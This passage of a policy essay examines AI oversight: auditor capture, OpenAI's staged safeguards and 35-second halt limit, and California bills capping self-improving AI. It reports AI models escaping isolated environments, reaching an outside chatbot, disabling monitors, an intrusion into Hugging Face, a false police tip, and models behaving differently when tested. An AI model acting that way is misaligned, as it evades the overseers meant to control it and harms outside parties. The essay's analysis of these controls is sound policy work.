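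Dropping that presumption was probably wise, given what happened in Gujarat. The presumption would have made a certificate valuable in court even if the audit was poor, and so encouraged developers to look for a lenient auditor. But without it, developers have less reason to buy an audit.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Routine re-checks | Who gets the full findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
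| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | None | Regulator |
| Gujarat, reformed system | A lottery | Central pool | 20% of readings | Regulator |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement | METR's donors, plus free model use | None | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by invitation | METR's donors, plus free model use | None | Anthropic |
| IVO under SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | Usually the developer | None required | The law doesn't say |

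### The case for private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has made the best-known case for giving private bodies this kind of role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves are accountable to nobody. They propose that a government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

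Competition would reward private regulators that found cheaper or better ways to control a risk. If one developed an automatic monitor that does the work of 20 inspectors, developers would have a reason to switch to that regulator. Private regulators could also pay enough to attract people who would otherwise work for AI companies. To stop regulators from competing by being lenient, the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

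This is a good answer to the shortage of expertise. The EU's evaluation unit started enforcement with 36 staff. But the safeguard against leniency depends on the government being able to measure results. It could do that for a common harm, such as crashes by self-driving cars, but not for AI catastrophes, which are too rare. For those, it would have to check the quality of the audits directly, as the technicians did in Gujarat.

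SB 813 also adopts only part of the idea. Developers can choose among state-approved private bodies (IVOs), but the bill doesn't set outcomes or require anyone to take part. An IVO must send the state a yearly report on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding, but it doesn't have to report how many problems it found or how often it was wrong.

### When both sides want to look rigorous

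An honest auditor can still be of little use. A developer wants a report that reassures customers and courts, and an auditor wants a reputation for thoroughness and another contract. Both can get what they want from a long report on many tests if none of the tests was likely to find anything serious. A customer who sees only the report can't easily tell whether the tests were demanding.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain how a developer decides how much evidence to make available and, separately, how much to spend on reducing harm. In the model, customers insist on a minimum of evidence. The developer provides exactly that much, because providing more would cost money and make the developer easier to penalise. It reduces harm only as far as the threat of a penalty makes worthwhile.

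In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm would be 60% if the developer did nothing. When customers find it hard to switch suppliers and there is no independent audit, the developer reduces it only to 37%. Easier switching brings it down to 27%, and adding a strong right of independent audit brings it to zero. The numbers are invented, so only the direction of the effects is meaningful.

The model treats the audit as a fixed outside force with no interests of its own. Burnat and Davidson mention only in passing, citing the economist Jean Tirole, that companies can capture auditors and so weaken oversight. Their equations still show roughly how much capture could raise the risk. If switching is hard and the audit has only a tenth of the strength it has in the example, the chance of harm is about 28%, compared with 37% with no audit. The developer could still truthfully tell its customers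 that an independent organisation had audited it.

Gujarat is good evidence that this objection applies when firms choose and pay their own auditors. METR's experience suggests that relying on a company for access can create a milder form of the same pressure. Assigning auditors at random would weaken both pressures, but it needs a reasonably large pool of qualified auditors, and few organisations can yet do this work on frontier models. Back-checks need a smaller pool, because a second team repeats only a sample of the first team's work. California's agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO that misrepresents its findings, but SB 813 doesn't require anyone to repeat audits to check for misrepresentation.

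## Combined rules proposed or adopted for AI

An independent auditor can check whether a developer follows a rule, but someone still has to choose the rule. Researchers have studied fatigue limits for decades, and copying what worked would save AI regulators a lot of time. How much they can copy depends on how similar the risks of AI are to those of fatigue.

| | Fatigue at work | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
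| Can anyone measure the hazard directly? | Fairly well, from sleep, sleepiness ratings and reaction times | Partly, from tests that can understate a model's ability |
| Is its relation to harm known? | Partly, from driving experiments and crash data | No |
| Are near misses plentiful? | Yes | Yes for hacking and loss of control, no for biological weapons |
| Does the hazard stay the same between measurements? | Yes, people need as much sleep as they did 20 years ago | No, developers replace models within months |
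| How bad could the worst single event be? | Several hundred deaths in an air crash | No clear upper limit |

AI and aviation safety are most alike in how they can use near misses. A regulator could learn from OpenAI's dozens of loss-of-control incidents much as an airline learns from reports of pilots nodding off.

Measurement is harder for AI than for fatigue. Fatigue has no perfect measure, but a wrist monitor records how long a pilot slept regardless of what the pilot wants it to show. An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Models also change too fast for long studies. The 2004 trial of shorter shifts for interns is still informative today, but a five-year study of an AI model would end long after its developer had replaced the model. A company's habits, such as how quickly staff respond to an alarm, change more slowly and are better suited to long studies.

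The difference in the worst event limits what an AI regulator can learn from experience. Suppose 99 AI accidents cost $1 million each and the hundredth costs $10 billion. The average is about $101 million, but a regulator who had seen only the first 99 would estimate it at $1 million. Airlines can adjust their rosters after small mistakes, but if an AI regulator waits to learn from mistakes, the largest one might happen first.

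The effect sizes from fatigue research therefore don't apply to AI, but its findings about how people respond to rules probably do. Truck drivers who sped up to make up for lost hours, and hospitals that shortened shifts without adding enough doctors, were responding to a limit rather than to anything specific to sleep. An AI developer under one limit and the same competition will also try to compensate in ways the limit doesn't cover.

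### Safety cases and a 35-second limit

OpenAI tightened its rules after the July intrusion and published them on November 18, 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model moves from research to internal use to release, and OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*.

During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access and monitors everything they produce, because it doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment, on filters and on monitoring. For release, it adds outside testing of its most capable models.

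The company also wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Ideally this would be a safety case, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that an aspiration. The paper says safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

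A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run won't harm anyone outside the company", and divides it into parts that evidence can support. Suppose tests suggest that a model escapes its isolated environment in 1 run out of 100, and that monitors miss 1 escape in 10. If the two failures are independent, then

chance of an undetected escape = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. If a model that can escape can usually disable the monitors too, the chance is close to 1 in 100. OpenAI's agents have already managed this in internal use, so a reviewer should demand good evidence of independence. A written argument makes such an assumption easier to find than a long list of test results does.

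OpenAI's limit on stopping time is much easier to check. A central system called Control Room must stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to add a stop function to a program. For frontier models, output also stops if Control Room fails. An inspector could order surprise halts and time them. By the rule of three, 300 halts without a failure would put the failure rate below 1% under similar conditions, with 95% confidence.

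But the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system gives the order to stop. On September 20, a model in training reached an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Jobs now stop automatically when monitors detect internet access. If detection again took 15 minutes, the published limit would cover only 35 seconds of a response lasting 15 minutes and 35 seconds, or less than 4%. A limit on the time from escape to halt would track the risk better, though an inspector would have to stage escapes to test it.

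A large group of agents can do a lot in 35 seconds. OpenAI once put 10,000 of them to work on a single mathematical problem. If each took one action every five seconds, they could take 70,000 actions before the halt.

The main model in the July intrusion was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so a review before release wouldn't have covered it. Under the November rules, OpenAI would have had to keep it offline and monitor it from the start. This is an advantage over SB 53's transparency reports, which developers publish only when they release a model.

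The weakness is that OpenAI judges its own safety argument. An internal safety group can review decisions and a board committee oversees them, but no regulator has to accept the argument, as a regulator must for a British offshore platform. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In OpenAI's favour, its policy is to investigate every failed safeguard, even if nobody was harmed. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, but the internal safety group decides if staff disagree. The rules are also voluntary, unlike the regimes in other industries that measurably reduced harm.

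### OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI proposed a monitoring duty that would cover models still in training or evaluation. Incidents to monitor would include conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

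This definition depends on what a model does rather than how many people it hurts, so the law would cover near misses. The word "could" may also cover attempts that fail.

The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly have met the definition. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police probably wouldn't have, because it exposed nobody's confidential information. The bypassed paywall in Georgia is borderline, since the vote-count data may not have been confidential. An escape that compromised only OpenAI's own systems would fall outside the definition, although it might be a better warning of disaster than many incidents that qualify.

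Pranav Dixit of Business Insider gave a cynical reading of OpenAI's recent conduct, in which the company gets to say that its unreleased models are frighteningly good at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down. But Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps to hear this from OpenAI.

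The wording matters more than OpenAI's motives, because it closely fits the July accident and might not cover the next one. A narrow definition spares the state many trivial reports, but legislators could keep most of that benefit and still cover serious breaches of a developer's own systems. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, which left legislators little time to write such a definition.

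### A speed limit on self-improvement

Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a stricter bill on December 7, the first day of the next session. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act would set "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. It deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

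Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power developers could use for work on self-improving AI. Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Each month, developers would report how much computing power they used for safety and how much for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, which is a form of company-based trigger.

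A cap on the share of computing power a developer can use for self-improvement doesn't cap the amount. If the limit is 20% and the developer's total computing power grows fourfold in a year, the amount it can use for self-improvement also grows fourfold. To keep that amount constant, the state would have to cut the limit by about 29% every quarter, from 20% to 14%, 10%, 7% and 5%. The quarterly reviews would allow this, but only if officials were willing to keep tightening the rule against five of the most powerful companies in the state.

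Developers could also move work between categories. Staff already use AI for much of their ordinary research, and a project that teaches a model to find flaws in code could count as safety work, product development or self-improvement. Monthly verification would make false labels riskier, but honest evaluators could still disagree about a mixed project. Like the truck drivers, a developer could also obey the cap and still go faster, for example by getting more out of each operation.

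The waiting period is easier to check because it depends on dates. If each new model helped to build the next, a four-week wait would lengthen the 11-week gap between OpenAI's two Astra models to 15 weeks and cut the number of generations per year by about a quarter. Developers that prepare several models at once would be slowed less.

Picking the five fastest laboratories might be the hardest part. Even with unusually good access, METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only within a wide range. Two laboratories close to fifth place could easily swap ranks depending on the method. A trigger based on spending would track speed less precisely but be much harder to dispute.

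If the bill had applied in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have had to open their computing records to evaluators every month. Matching METR's staffing at Anthropic across five laboratories would take 12 or 13 evaluators, who could perhaps come from the verification organisations that California plans to approve. The caps wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during a test of hacking ability.

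Other proposals would go further or begin with measurement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package, introduced the same day, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna has planned a ban, with criminal penalties, that would last until federal safeguards exist. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representative Whitesides supports, would instead let federal evaluators request developers' internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. A regulator would need figures like these to set a sensible cap, so monitoring could come first and a cap could follow.

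CSIS found that the strictest state proposals up to June 2026 had failed, and that none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept the shutdown duty from the vetoed SB 1047. A month later, two members of Congress revived the idea. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Such a law could use OpenAI's 35 seconds as a starting figure.

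### Making developers pay for harm

Liability could avoid the need to choose a proxy. A developer that has to pay for all the damage it causes gains from any safeguard that costs less than the damage it prevents, and no official has to decide which safeguard that is. SB 53 does little to strengthen liability. San Francisco Public Press' *California pushes AI regulation as experts reveal looming dangers* noted, while SB 53 was still a bill, that it wouldn't make it easier to sue AI companies for harm.

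Liability works badly when the damage is larger than the company can pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is only $10 million. A safeguard costing $50 million a year that removed the risk would prevent more expected damage than it cost, but the company would spend $40 million a year more than it expected to save.

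A law could require developers to buy insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to inspect them and charge careless ones more. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from, so they would have to use test scores, incident histories and audits, the same proxies regulators use. Unlike a regulator, though, an insurer that relies on a bad proxy may lose its own money and switch to a better one.

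Insurers also have limited funds, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. US nuclear operators supplement their insurance with a shared pool, and the two together provide roughly $16 billion for a large accident. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about ¥21.5 trillion (nearly $190 billion at the time). A similar pool for AI would help with medium-sized accidents but could fall far short in a catastrophe.

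The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an intrusion does $1 million in damage, and 1 in 1,000 such intrusions would cause $100 billion. A court could add $100 million in punitive damages, which a large developer can afford, and so charge for the risk of catastrophe before one happens. In the Hugging Face case, this would go far beyond what the victim lost. But nobody knows the real probability, so a judge would have to estimate how often near misses become disasters, just as a regulator would.

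Lawsuits also depend on evidence, and companies have a reason not to create it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite legal advice that warns firms against putting dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers may find the documents. They want the law to require risk assessments and to let courts compare a developer's records with those of its peers. Paperwork would then be useful even if no inspector read it, because a developer that documented a danger and ignored it would have a weaker case in court.

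### Rules now, or evidence first

Several politicians and researchers have argued that strict rules should wait for better evidence. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed the bill. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that nobody has past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from human-level AI. The July intrusion has weakened the case for waiting to regulate loss-of-control risks, but it doesn't provide the missing data on mass casualties.

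A related worry is that early rules will lock in the wrong measure. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early choices can create "enduring path dependencies", though they don't argue against acting. They recommend that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as update its value. There is some evidence for this worry. The EU left its compute threshold unchanged when it amended the AI Act in July 2026, and some limits on working hours remain too loose because of precedent.

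OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them with experience. This works if revisions can fix what is wrong with a rule. The quarterly reviews in the Becker bill could correct a cap that was too high, but they wouldn't help if the share of computing power was the wrong thing to measure. An expiry date would at least force legislators to defend the measure again.

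Casper and colleagues argue that waiting is dangerous because some systems work well until they fail disastrously. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986. At the usual 95% confidence level, nine successful flights rule out only failure rates above about 28%. Casper and colleagues add that companies choose which problems to disclose, so a lack of public evidence partly reflects a lack of disclosure rules.

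They distinguish process rules, which govern how developers work, from substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and they don't conclude that every strict rule is justified. Uncertainty can be a fair reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence at a fairly low cost. By this standard, California could immediately require the monthly reports in the Becker bill and the monitoring OpenAI asked for, but the cap on computing power needs a stronger case.

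The case for a cap depends on how much it reduces the risk, as well as on the size of the possible harm. Suppose a catastrophe costing $1 trillion has a 1% chance of happening each year, for an expected loss of $10 billion a year. A rule that costs $2 billion a year is worth having if it halves the risk, which saves $5 billion, but not if it cuts the risk by only a tenth, which saves $1 billion. Supporters of a cap would therefore need some evidence of how much it slows dangerous work, and the monthly reports could begin to provide it.
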